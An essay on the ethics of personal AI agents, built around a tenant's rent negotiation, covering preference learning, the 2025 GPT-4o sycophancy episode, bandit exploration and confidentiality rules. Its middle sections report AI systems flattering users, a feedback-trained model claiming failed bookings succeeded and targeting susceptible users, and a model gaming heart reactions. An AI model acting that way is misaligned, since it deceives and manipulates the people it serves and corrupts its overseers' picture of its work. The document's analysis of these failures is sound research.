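Suppose the agent can open a negotiation with a firm letter, which threatens to move out, or a careful one, which doesn't. Of every 100 tenants, 80 could easily move, and the firm letter saves each of them $10 a month more than the careful one would. The other 20 are like Ana and can't leave. Some of their landlords call the bluff, and the firm letter leaves these tenants worse off by $100 a month on average. Across all 100 tenants, the advantage of the firm letter is

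0.8 × $10 − 0.2 × $100 = −$12,

so a provider that had to choose one letter for everybody should choose the careful one. But if it asks tenants which letter served them better, and they all know and answer honestly, 80% will choose the firm one. The most widely used kind of reward model, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, converts that share into a difference in score of ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39 points in favour of the firm letter. The $100 has no effect on the score, which would be the same if Ana stood to lose $1,000.

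Training then exaggerates the majority's lead. By the formula for Ana's mistake, a model that started out writing each letter half the time would write the firm one 80% of the time at β = 1. At β = 3, it would write the firm one 98% of the time, even though one tenant in five doesn't prefer it.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) traces this to hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's judgements but is missing from the reward model's data. In the paper's example, a chatbot for college applicants learns mostly from well-off students, who would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot mentions it less. Most students benefit slightly, but poorer students may never find out how they could afford college.

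Their main theorem shows that a standard reward model trained on such data ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule. An option's Borda count is the average probability that people prefer it to each of the others. With only two letters, the majority's choice wins, but with more, the result can depend on which other letters people were comparing.

Suppose the provider also tests four clumsy letters. Every tenant prefers the careful letter to these, but tenants like Ana prefer any of them to the firm one. The firm letter wins 80% of the votes in each of its five comparisons. The careful letter wins 20% against the firm one and 100% against each of the clumsy ones, for an average of 84%. The careful letter now ranks first, although no tenant's preferences have changed.

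Collecting more comparisons would not solve this. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that learns only which option people preferred can always recover the ranking by average benefit, even from unlimited data, because a comparison doesn't record how much anybody stood to gain or lose. They also prove that if the hidden differences between users act like random noise that affects every option in the same way, the learned ranking usually matches the ranking by average benefit. That condition may be roughly true when people judge whether a summary is clear, but it is plainly false when some tenants can move and others can't. Giving strong preferences more weight would not be safe either, since the users with the most extreme preferences could then dictate how the model treats everyone else.

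### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI trained a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, with several changes at once. It added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and tried to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check (*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025).

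The new version did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy that could have resolved the disagreement, so it went with the users' response. The release began on 24 April and finished the next day.

The model flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. When somebody jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it replied that the idea had potential. On Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback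 and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

Later reporting showed that the comparison tests had strongly favoured the release. For the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI had tested several candidates on users, and a version that staff called HH clearly won. Four employees said that users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH prolonged conversations and praised users too much, but OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and released it.

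The A/B test seems to have worked, since it correctly found that people liked HH and returned to it. A larger test with the same measures would probably have made OpenAI more confident in a bad decision. A different kind of evidence stopped the update: public complaints from people who could see what the model was doing to its answers.

OpenAI withdrew HH and replaced it with a version from late March. That version was also sycophantic, as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged, but the company wanted to keep its gains in maths, science and coding. In August, OpenAI released GPT-5, which validated users less. By October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT was telling staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and a memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

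Lange would call daily use a signal of engagement, and some direct evidence suggests that it is a poor guide to whether users benefit. When OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for a month, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't prove that heavy use harmed them, because lonely people may simply use chatbots more. But a company would still be wrong to count the heaviest users as its greatest successes.

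### Singling out susceptible users

GPT-4o flattered nearly everyone, which is partly why OpenAI noticed quickly. A model that behaved badly with only a few people would be harder to catch, and an earlier experiment suggested that training on feedback could produce such a model.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Llama-3-8B-Instruct is a small open model that already had safety training, and another copy of it played most of the users. The four settings were therapy-like conversations, travel bookings, advice on risky choices and political questions. In each round, the researchers collected conversations with the latest version of the model and trained it on those that users had rated especially well or badly. They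 continued until the ratings stopped improving.

When every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, the model learned it within a few rounds. In the booking setting, the reservation tool failed, but the user couldn't see the failure. The model learned to claim the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of the trip.

The researchers then made only some of the therapy users susceptible, with background descriptions suggesting that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The other users' descriptions suggested that they made up their own minds. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in those users and give everyone else sensible advice. It could also do this using other cues, when users weren't described as gullible.

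Neither obvious remedy worked reliably. Adding safety examples, even up to 75% of the training data, did little to stop the harmful therapy replies. When another model filtered out problematic conversations before training, the booking agent stopped lying about reservations but learned to steer people away from booking. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also did not reveal the problem, since the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as the original.

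The experiment shows that a model can find and exploit a small group if the group's ratings reward it for doing so. It doesn't show how many real users would give such ratings, since the researchers wrote the simulated users to be exploitable. Later studies of real users have partly answered that question.

At Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to earn the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that people can leave on Meta AI's messages. They chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. They combined the predicted chance of a heart with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, and compared three versions on live users, each with at least a million prompts. The results depended heavily on how much weight the hearts received:

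| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the model learned to say "bye". The most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye in reply after reply when a user's messages were unclear. Few people left hearts. Only about one message in a thousand received one, so the 28% gain amounted to roughly 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship, but users who wanted practical help, such as with a lease, also got the more cheerful assistant.

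Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, make their moral judgements for them or script their personal decisions. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of these harms had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

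Ratings fell well below average when users had sent messages Claude wrote for them and showed signs of regretting it, but stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs. Feedback corrected the harm only where people noticed it. This is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide, because the ratings applied to whole conversations and nobody knows how the same users would have rated better replies. Neither Sharma and colleagues nor Han and colleagues tested whether a model treats susceptible users differently. Their work makes the incentive that Williams and colleagues simulated more believable but doesn't confirm the targeting.

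### What feedback gets right

Users' feedback is still useful. Programmers using Cursor accepted suggestions more often from a model that learned from their reactions. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, as OpenAI observed when explaining its mistake. Han and colleagues found that hearts and helpfulness mostly rose together across replies, and that problems came from optimizing too strongly for hearts. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) describes a method that learns from what people write in ordinary conversations and from each person's longer history. The method clearly outperformed strong alternatives when the researchers measured results user by user, which is the comparison that matters to Ana.

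Keeping separate reward models for separate goals also helps, because a provider can then see when they disagree. Han and colleagues also suggest rewarding hearts only when a reply already scores well on helpfulness, so that charm could not make up for a bad answer. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They used it to pick the best of up to 32 replies to prompts designed to elicit replies that took over users' decisions. Such replies became neither much more nor much less common, which suggests that the reward model did not pass on users' apparent preference for them but did not discourage them either.

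Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. They prove that the right penalty stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing the model's behaviour as little as possible. The method needs a reliable way to detect agreement, which is difficult when a user only hints at her belief. The model may also learn to exploit the detector's errors during training.

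A more direct remedy for averaging is to give the reward model the missing context, which still allows it to learn from everyone's data. If it is told that Ana can't move, it can learn from the other 19 tenants like her to score the careful letter higher for them, and still score the firm one higher for the other 80. When the context is unknown, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the reward model estimate a range of scores for each reply instead of a single number. The provider could tell from a wide range that the firm letter suits some tenants and badly hurts others, and the agent could ask Ana whether she is prepared to leave before it writes anything.

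They tested this on a dataset in which some people had judged replies for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, with no labels showing the reward model which standard had been used. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply higher 25% of the time. A version that estimated a range of scores for each reply and used the low end did so 13% of the time, and was only slightly less accurate about helpfulness. The method can detect disagreement but can't identify which side Ana is on.

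A model can also misuse personal context. Ana's inability to move and another user's being easily persuaded are the same kind of information, and a model that adapts to one can adapt to the other. Whether this helps Ana depends on the reward. A model rewarded for lowering her rent will use what it knows about the school to write a better letter, while one rewarded for her approval will use it to work out what she would like to hear. OpenAI reported that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect.

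### A model trained only on Ana

Suppose the provider gave Ana her own copy of the model and trained it only on her feedback. Training would no longer average her preferences with other users', but it would still teach the model to flatter her, because it would still reward responses she approves of. It would also still teach the model to lie about work she can't see. If a booking fails and she gives a thumbs up to a false confirmation, her copy will learn to send more of them.

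Ana's own copy might flatter her more than the shared model does. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy is worst when the person who wrote the question also rates the answer, because that person will share any misconceptions in the question and another rater might not. Williams and colleagues expected manipulation to get worse if providers trained a separate model for each user. Neither group tested its prediction, but the reasoning is sound. It suggests that somebody other than Ana should sometimes judge what her agent writes, although that person would have to read about her rent and her son's school.

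A private copy would also learn very slowly. If Ana sent her agent 20 messages a day and left hearts on its replies as rarely as Meta's users do, the agent would receive a heart about every 50 days. Her copy would have to start from a model that had learned from other people, or rely on subtler signs than ratings, such as how she edits its drafts.

Pooling feedback affects manipulation more than flattery. A private copy could learn to exploit Ana's weaknesses only after she had rewarded it for doing so. A shared model could use a tactic on her the first time they spoke, because it had worked on people like her, and the harm to a small group would hardly affect the provider's averages. But pooling also makes some failures easier to discover. Because many people were using HH and comparing what it told them, OpenAI learned within days that it was a mistake. If Ana's agent alone had started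 telling her that all her ideas were brilliant, she might have believed it.

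## What does a user lose when the assistant experiments in order to learn?

OpenAI could only find out whether users preferred HH by giving it to some of them. Every provider with a new version or tactic has the same problem. Some users have to try it first, and they may get worse service than the provider already knew how to give. This loss comes before any training and would remain even if all users wanted the same thing and gave perfect feedback.

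Mathematicians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler faces a row of machines that pay out at different rates, and she can only learn about a machine by playing it. On each turn she can exploit what she knows by playing the machine that has paid best so far, or explore by playing another, partly to learn how well it pays. The gambler pays for what she learns and benefits from it later, but when an assistant explores, one user bears any loss and other users usually get most of the benefit.

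### A trial on 100 tenants

Suppose 10,000 tenants will each ask their agent to negotiate one lease renewal. With the agent's usual opening, method A, the landlord agrees to a lower rent 70% of the time. The provider's engineers have written a new opening, method B, that nobody has used. They think B is equally likely to work 50% or 80% of the time, so they expect a success rate of 65%.

An agent loyal only to the tenant it was serving would choose A, since 70% is better than 65%, and it would make the same choice for all 10,000 tenants. It would be following the greedy rule, which is to always pick the option that looks best on the evidence so far. Because using A provides no evidence about B, the agent would never learn whether B is better.

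Now suppose the provider picks 100 tenants at random, serves them first and uses B for all of them. The expected cost is

100 × (0.70 − 0.65) = 5 successes.

If B turns out to work 80% of the time, the other 9,900 tenants get B and each gains 10 percentage points. If not, they get A as before. Their expected gain is

9,900 × ½ × 0.10 = 495 successes.

This assumes that the trial identifies B correctly, which is nearly true, since with 100 tenants it would mislead the provider less than once in a thousand times. The net gain is 490 successes, or 0.049 per tenant. A tenant who doesn't yet know whether the provider will pick her can do the same sum for herself:

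0.99 × 0.05 − 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.049.

Once the provider has picked her, she expects to lose 0.05, and she gets nothing in return if she negotiates only once. Her actual chance of success falls by 20 percentage points if B is the bad version and rises by 10 if B is the good one.

The usual measure of such losses is regret, the number of successes users would have had if the provider had always known the best method, minus the number they had. The greedy rule has no regret if B is bad and a regret of 1,000 if B is good, for an average of 500. The trial has a regret of 20 if B is bad and none if B is good, for an average of 10. By this measure, the trial is much better. But regret is a total, so it would be the same if one person bore all the losses.

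Companies use regret in this sense. DoorDash, a delivery company, has built a bandit platform for its own product tests, and *Experimentation at DoorDash with a multi-armed bandit platform* (Huang and Weinstein, 2025) describes regret as the opportunity cost of sending people to a worse version. An ordinary A/B test keeps sending people to the worse version until its planned end date, even when that version is clearly losing. A bandit algorithm sends fewer people to it as results come in, though some must still get it.

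A user can benefit from experiments on rare tasks only if other people take part in them. If Ana ran the experiment alone and used B for her first 20 negotiations, she would expect to lose 20 × 0.05, or one success. Each later negotiation would gain her 0.05 successes on average, so she would need another 20 to recover the loss. She would actually break even after about 45 negotiations, not 40, because after 20 attempts she would still reject a good B about 9% of the time and keep a bad one about 6% of the time. A programmer may accept 40 suggestions in a morning, but Ana renews her lease once a year.

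### What the exploration bonus measures

Better rules than a fixed trial decide how much to explore as they go. The upper-confidence-bound rule gives every option a score,

score = average success so far + √(2 ln *t* / *n*),

where *t* is the number of choices the system has made in total and *n* is the number of times it has chosen this option. It then picks the option with the highest score. The square root is the exploration bonus, which is large for options the system has rarely tried and shrinks as it tries them more. In effect, the rule treats each option as if it were about as good as the evidence plausibly allows.

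The bonus also limits how far the rule departs from the present user's interest. The rule picks B over A only if B's larger bonus makes up for its lower average, so when it picks B, B can't look worse than A by more than the difference between their bonuses. Suppose A has worked for 70% of 9,000 tenants and B for 60% of 100. A's bonus is 0.045 and B's is 0.427, so the next tenant gets B, although it looks 10 points worse for her. She would still get B if it looked 35 points worse. If B's success rate stayed at 60%, the rule would keep choosing B until about 870 tenants had tried it.

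*The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) interprets exploration as a burden that future users impose on the current one, since the system would pass over the best-looking option only for their sake. A provider using the bonus rule could measure this burden by recording, for every user, how much worse the chosen option looked than the best-looking one, and an auditor could add up the amounts. The record would measure the assistant's loyalty rather than the user's outcome, because a user who gets B against her apparent interest may still do better with it.

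Thompson sampling, another common rule, picks each option with a probability equal to its current chance of being the best. In the example, B has a 50% chance of being better than A, so half of the first tenants would get it. If B then worked for 12 of the first 20 who tried it, its chance of being the good version would fall to about 16%, and so would the share of new tenants who got it. This rule adds no bonus, but the provider can still calculate the sacrifice by multiplying B's share by the gap between its estimated success rate and A's. At the start that is 0.5 × 0.05, or 0.025 successes per tenant.

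### When exploration is nearly free

The greedy rule fails in the example because A looks better for every tenant. Suppose instead that the engineers expect B to work 75% of the time for the fifth of tenants who have rented from the same landlord for years, and 62.5% of the time for the rest. B's average is still 65%, but the greedy rule now gives it to 2,000 long-standing tenants because it looks better for them. The provider therefore learns about B without giving any tenant an option that looks worse for them. If B does much better than expected, the provider can raise its estimate for other tenants too.

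Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017) prove in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* that the greedy rule is good enough for choosing between two options if users' circumstances vary in the right way, a condition they call covariate diversity. They also propose an algorithm, Greedy-First, that uses incoming data to decide whether it needs to explore at all. In simulations, it explored less and performed better than Thompson sampling and upper-confidence-bound rules.

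Kannan and colleagues (2018), in *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm for the Linear Contextual Bandit*, add a little random variation to user circumstances chosen by an adversary. That variation is enough for the greedy rule to learn, though the guarantee weakens as the variation shrinks. Under similar conditions, Raghavan and colleagues show that a greedy rule that updates in batches does almost as well as any other algorithm could. The batched rule's regret after *T* users grows no faster than about *T*^(1/3), compared with √*T* in the worst case without such variation. For a million users, ignoring constants and slowly growing factors, that is a regret of 100 instead of 1,000.

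If these conditions held for personal agents, a provider could serve each user as well as it knew how and still learn from all of them. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) draws this conclusion about bandit systems in general, but adds that real-world learning and the ethics of exploration need more research.

These conditions are demanding, however. The covariate diversity of Bastani and colleagues implies that each option is best for a fixed share of users. A new method may look worse for everybody, and then the greedy rule never tries it. The results of Kannan and colleagues for options that each follow their own formula also require substantial data at the start, as Raghavan and colleagues point out, and a new method has none.

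All three analyses also assume that expected success is a linear function of what the system knows about the user and the option. This assumption lets the system extrapolate from people who got an option to people who didn't. But a firm letter might work slightly less well as moving gets harder for the tenant, then fail badly once the tenant can't move at all, and a linear model would miss that drop. Free exploration therefore seems realistic for choosing among established ways of doing a task for varied users, but much less so for introducing something new.

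### When a few users pay for everyone

When exploration leaves users worse off, it may do so for only a small group. Raghavan and colleagues illustrate this with drivers who must each cross one of two bridges. Of a million drivers, a majority of 950,000 can reach only the top bridge. Of the other 50,000, 47,500 can reach only the bottom bridge and 2,500 can reach either. A recommendation matters only to those 2,500.

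An upper-confidence-bound rule that learns from everybody soon has much more data about the top bridge than the bottom one. The rule gives a larger bonus to the bridge with less data, so it will tend to send the 2,500 over the bottom bridge. If it had learned only from the minority, it would have had more data about the bottom bridge and would have tended to send them over the top. The majority's data therefore slows the 2,500 down if the top bridge is faster and helps them if the bottom bridge is faster. Raghavan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always come close to the better of these two results, because finding out which bridge is faster requires sending people across.

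Each bridge is equally fast for everyone who crosses it, so one policy would suit all drivers if the system knew it. The minority's loss here therefore doesn't come from differences in preference. A tenant could be in a similar position if most tenants had only one sensible letter to send and she was among the few who had to choose between two letters of nearly equal merit. Raghavan and colleagues show that the harm from the majority's presence almost disappears when users vary enough for the greedy rule to work.

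*Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (2021) studies how to divide the losses from exploration between groups, since an ordinary learning rule doesn't guarantee any particular division. *Multi-disciplinary fairness considerations in machine learning for clinical trials* (2022) observes that most earlier research on fairness in bandits examined whether the algorithm treats the options fairly and focused much less on the people who receive them.

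### Persuading people to go first

A driver can ignore her navigation app, so an app that recommends routes in order to learn about them has to give her a reason to follow its advice. One way is to tell her less of what it knows. The president of Waze, a navigation company, acknowledged that its app sometimes recommends a route because it has no information about that route. Kremer, Mansour and Perry (2014) discuss this example in *Implementing the "Wisdom of the Crowd"* and work out how often a platform can "sacrifice" its users in this way without losing their cooperation.

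In the paper's simplest example, two options have fixed values that nobody knows at first. The first is equally likely to be worth anything from −1 to 5, and the second anything from −5 to 5, so their averages are 2 and 0. The first user picks the first option, and the platform sees its value. If the platform publishes it, the second user will try the other option only if the published value is below 0, which happens one time in six.

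If the platform doesn't reveal the first option's value, it can recommend the second option whenever the first was worth 1 or less. The second user then knows only that the first option was worth between −1 and 1. That averages 0, the same as the second option, so he has no reason to refuse. The platform now explores one time in three. But when the first option was worth 1, the platform sends him to an option it knows is worse on average.

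Later users are easier to persuade. To the third user, a recommendation of the second option might mean that somebody has already tried it and found it better, or that the platform wants him to test it. The chance that it has already proved better makes it worth the risk of being the tester. If the first option was worth 2, he is the tester, and his expected loss is 2. Kremer and colleagues prove that the number of people who have to test is limited, however many users follow. The average loss compared with an all-powerful planner therefore shrinks towards zero as the platform grows.

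That is reassuring about the average, but the method still works only if the tester doesn't know what the platform knows. Data & Society's *The Wisdom of the Captured* asks whether navigation services that learn from their users violate expectations the services created. A driver who thinks her app is finding her the best route would probably say that they do.

A platform can also pay people to explore. *Fairness Incentives for Myopic Agents* (2017) places this approach in a wider literature on short-sighted users who experiment too little on their own. In the tenants' case, if a success is worth $20, the provider could cover the 100 testers' expected losses by paying them $1 each, or $100 in all, for a trial worth $9,800 to the group. A dollar would not make up for a failed negotiation, but the tenant would have known about the risk and been paid something for taking it.

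Being able to refuse protects drivers better than it protects users of personal agents. A driver sees the recommended route before she takes it and may know a better one. Ana may approve her letter, but she won't see the letter the agent would have written if it hadn't been experimenting, and some agents act without asking. Their providers could tell users nothing, so they wouldn't need a clever disclosure policy.

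### A minimum for every user

*Fiduciary Bandits* (Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2019) suggests that users could reasonably see this kind of exploration as a betrayal of trust. It compares several promises a system could make to each individual and calculates how much worse off each promise would leave everybody else.

The strictest promise is to act as a fiduciary, using everything the system knows. Only the greedy rule satisfies it, so the system learns very little. Bahar and colleagues also consider weaker promises, which compare the user's result with what she would have got without the system.

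Their example works well with letters to a landlord. Suppose a tenant who wrote her own letter would save $80 a month. The agent has two untested letters, X and Y, and expects them to save $100 and $50. Once it has tried a letter, it knows what that letter will save anyone. Under the stricter of the weak promises, every letter it sends must look at least as good as the tenant's own, so it can test X but not Y. Under the looser one, only the average has to be good enough. The agent can then draw lots, sending X with a probability of 60% and Y with a probability of 40%, because

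0.6 × $100 + 0.4 × $50 = $80.

If it draws X, and X turns out to save $90, the looser promise still allows the agent to send Y to a quarter of later tenants. Each later tenant can then expect to save 0.75 × $90 + 0.25 × $50 = $80, as much as she would have expected to save alone. But the provider knew how to save each of them $90, and gave up an average of $10 of each tenant's savings to learn about Y. A tenant who pays for an agent presumably expects its best letter, not just one as good as her own.

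Keeping the looser promise may reduce the benefit to users as a group only a little. In one family of cases, where the possible rewards are evenly spread and the user's own option looks only slightly better than the others, users lose at most an eighth of the achievable benefit. In the worst cases, they lose most of it even under this promise, and can lose far more under the stricter one. The trial of method B would satisfy both promises if tenants negotiating alone succeeded 60% of the time, because even the 100 chosen tenants could expect a 65% success rate.

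These promises are best understood as a minimum that a provider could offer in addition to whatever users agree to. Personal agents already handle banking and health care, two of the fields where Bahar and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to relax the fiduciary standard.

### Experiments without an experimenter

In an ordinary A/B test, a person decides what to compare, how many users to include and when to stop. A bandit algorithm makes many of these decisions itself, user by user. Bird, Barocas and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring or Exploiting?*, were among the first to examine the ethics of this practice, which they call autonomous experimentation. Bird had also helped build such a system, described in *A Multiworld Testing Decision Service* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016).

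Bird and colleagues raised questions about the design of autonomous experiments, their effects on users and their resistance to some common safeguards. They considered these questions urgent because companies might use such systems in services that large populations depend on, such as transport and health care. Companies were already trying out the techniques on a massive scale, while public controversy had concentrated on experiments at platforms like Facebook.

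Two of the same researchers, Fernando Diaz and Solon Barocas, organised a *Workshop on the Ethics of Online Experimentation*. Its announcement states more bluntly that even an experiment meant only to improve a product is increasingly an experiment on people, because it systematically varies what they experience.

In their talk on the paper, Bird and colleagues apply three principles of research ethics. Beneficence means minimising the risk to users, which in the trial of method B favours testing on as few tenants as will give a reliable answer, and stopping early if it goes badly. Justice means distributing that risk fairly, which favours picking tenants at random, whereas an efficient algorithm may concentrate on the people it can learn most from, like the 2,500 drivers with a choice of bridge. Respect for persons means protecting users' autonomy by letting tenants refuse. Those who stay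 may differ from those who refuse, which would make the results less useful.

The principles are easier to apply when someone can explain why an agent treated a user as it did. If Ana asked why her agent had used the riskier opening, the true explanation might be that its exploration bonus was larger that afternoon. The people responsible are those who chose the rule and decided which tasks the agent could experiment on, and they may not have considered leases.

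### Exploration in language-model agents

Language models don't seem to explore much by themselves. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) reports that they often default to greedy choices in bandit problems. Training them on such problems lowers their regret, but it does so through more sophisticated exploitation. So when a deployed assistant experiments on a user, the cause is probably something the provider built around the model, such as an A/B test or a training method that needs variety.

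At Cursor, Jackson and colleagues let the Tab model "behave randomly" to some degree to learn which suggestions programmers accept. A programmer can dismiss a poor suggestion with a glance and a keystroke, but failed experiments will waste more time as agents take on longer tasks. Jackson and colleagues expect Composer to work in the background for hours at a time, so a failed experiment would waste a user's afternoon. Feedback would also be rarer but clearer, because users would be judging a finished result.

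Better algorithms can reduce the number of experiments. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a small Google model by asking people which of two replies they preferred. The model wrote 16 replies to each prompt. A reward model with 100 slightly different versions of its final layers then predicted which reply people would prefer in each possible pair, and the system asked people about the pair on which the predictions varied most. For a prompt about whether a comment was positive or negative, it would ask them to compare "positive" with "neutral" instead of two ways of saying "positive".

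With fewer than 20,000 answers, the method matched ordinary training on 200,000. Asghari and colleagues project that with a million answers it would match ordinary training on a billion. All the answers came from a larger model trained on real people's judgements, so no users were involved and the result doesn't show how much real people would lose.

Comparing two replies is an unusually gentle form of exploration, since the user sees both and can keep the better one. Ana's agent could show her drafts in the old and new styles and let her choose for herself, though she might choose badly because she doesn't know how her landlord will react. An agent that acts for her can send only one letter. Asghari and colleagues leave agents, and actions with delayed consequences, for future work.

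Users can also lose time when an assistant asks them for feedback. *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (2026) describes a system that chooses which of several language models should answer each prompt, then decides whether to collect feedback on the answer. It has to limit these requests because feedback takes time or money. A user who helps such a system learn may therefore get a worse answer and also spend time judging it.

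### Agreeing before the draw

Before the provider picks 100 of the 10,000 tenants for the trial, each has a 1% chance of being picked and expects to gain from the trial. Similarly, Kremer and colleagues point out that in their model, users who think they are equally likely to be anywhere in the line have no conflict of interest with a planner who maximises the average. A well-informed tenant would therefore agree to the trial. The question is whether her agreement still justifies using B for her once the provider has picked her and knows that A looks better.

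To a large extent it does. Someone who buys insurance and never makes a claim has lost money, but nobody has wronged her, because she accepted the loss as part of an arrangement that was good for her. The chosen tenant also accepted her loss as part of such an arrangement. The case gets stronger the longer she stays. A user who takes part in 100 such experiments, each on a different task, will on average be a tester once and gain 4.9 successes overall.

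But her agreement covers only the gamble she accepted. If the provider tests new methods on whoever signs up first, an early user has much worse odds than 1%. A user who is about to leave the service can be harmed by the trial and won't benefit from its lessons, while people who join next year will benefit without having taken the risk. The calculation also counts every failure as equal. A tenant who can easily move may not mind a failed negotiation, whereas Ana would have to find a new school for her son. She might happily let the agent experiment on her grocery orders but still want its best-tested letter for her lease. A provider that allows this loses very little, because it can test openings on tenants with less to lose, as long as it remembers that they may not be typical.

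The arithmetic also doesn't remove the need to ask for consent, since under *Rukhadze* a fiduciary can't rely on consent he never sought. Medicine also requires equipoise, which is genuine uncertainty among experts about which treatment is better. Method B might not meet this condition, since the engineers' best guess is that it is five points worse.

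## May what is learned from one user be used to help another?

When the trial on 100 tenants ends, the provider knows whether method B works and can use that knowledge in anyone's negotiation, including a landlord's. The tenants who took part agreed to risk their own leases, but that doesn't mean they agreed to help landlords. Lawyers have long faced this problem because they serve many clients, and their rules distinguish the skills a lawyer gains through her work from the information a client has shared with her.

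### Skill and confidences

A lawyer who has negotiated 200 leases is better at it than one who has negotiated two because she has learned from working for her clients, and nobody expects her to forget what she learned. The American Bar Association's *Model Rules of Professional Conduct*, on which nearly every US state bases its rules, allow a lawyer who has often handled one type of problem for a client to take the opposite side of a similar problem later if the facts are distinct. But she may not use what she learned about the former client's affairs to his disadvantage unless he gives informed consent or the information has become generally known.

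According to the commentary on the rules, a lawyer who learns that her client intends to buy several plots of land may not buy one of them in competition with him. But if she learns how a government agency interprets a trade law while working for one client, she may use that to help her other clients. She learned both things through work for a client, but only using the first can hurt the client she learned it from.

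The general law of agency is stricter, because it applies even when no harm results. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law quoted by the course provider Sophia, an agent may not use nonpublic information from the relationship for her own purposes or for anyone else's benefit unless the principal consents. A business law textbook from Saylor Academy adds that the prohibition covers information unrelated to the agent's task and continues after she resigns. She may then compete with her former principal but may not use his secrets. Under this rule, a provider could not start training on Ana's old negotiation just because she had cancelled her subscription.

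Suppose the provider learns from thousands of leases that a counteroffer works better when it lists three comparable flats. This counts as skill by any standard, because the provider can state the lesson without mentioning Ana, and she would lose nothing if her landlord read it.

Her $1,900 limit is confidential by any standard. The provider would be misusing that information if it let the landlord's agent draw on it to work out that $1,890 was a safe demand, even if no one ever saw the figure.

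The pattern that tenants with a child in a nearby school usually give in at the second refusal is harder to classify. It doesn't identify anyone, and an experienced lawyer might call it a feel for the market. But it is useful almost entirely to landlords, and it came from tenants who were trying to pay less. The lawyers' rules would probably let a tenants' lawyer who began representing landlords use this kind of knowledge, as long as she didn't use a former client's secrets against him.

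That tolerance makes sense for people, because a lawyer can't unlearn her experience, and a rule requiring her to would stop lawyers from changing sides. A provider has less of an excuse, because it chooses what to train on and can apply a lesson from thousands of tenants in every landlord's negotiation at once. So there is a good case for treating a pattern that a provider extracts from its clients' files as a shared confidence, even if the same pattern would count as skill in a lawyer.

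### Acting for both sides

The lawyer in these examples changes sides between cases, whereas Ana's provider may serve her and her landlord at the same time. Serving both at once is dual agency, which the law allows only if both principals consent after the agent has told each about the other. The agent must also deal fairly with both.

Estate agents often act for both buyer and seller. In California, an agent who does so may not tell the buyer, without the seller's permission, that the seller would take less than the asking price. The agent knows what each side would accept but has to act as though she doesn't, which may limit how hard she can bargain for either.

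Software could keep two clients' information separate much more easily than colleagues in a law firm, who talk to each other. Ana's agent and her landlord's can run in separate sessions with separate memories, so that neither has access to what the other's user said. A provider that served both sides without this separation would break the most basic rule of dual agency.

But both sessions use the same model. If it has learned in training when tenants like Ana give in, it can use that knowledge for the landlord without opening her file. Separating the two users while the agents are running does not remove what the model has already learned from their combined data. American antitrust authorities recently faced the same problem with software that sets rents.

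### Competing landlords, one model

RealPage licenses software that recommends rents to landlords. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), two RealPage products drew on confidential data from competing landlords, including rental applications, signed leases, expected occupancy, renewal offers, and whether tenants had accepted those offers. RealPage used these data both to train its models and to calculate recommendations for each landlord's competitors.

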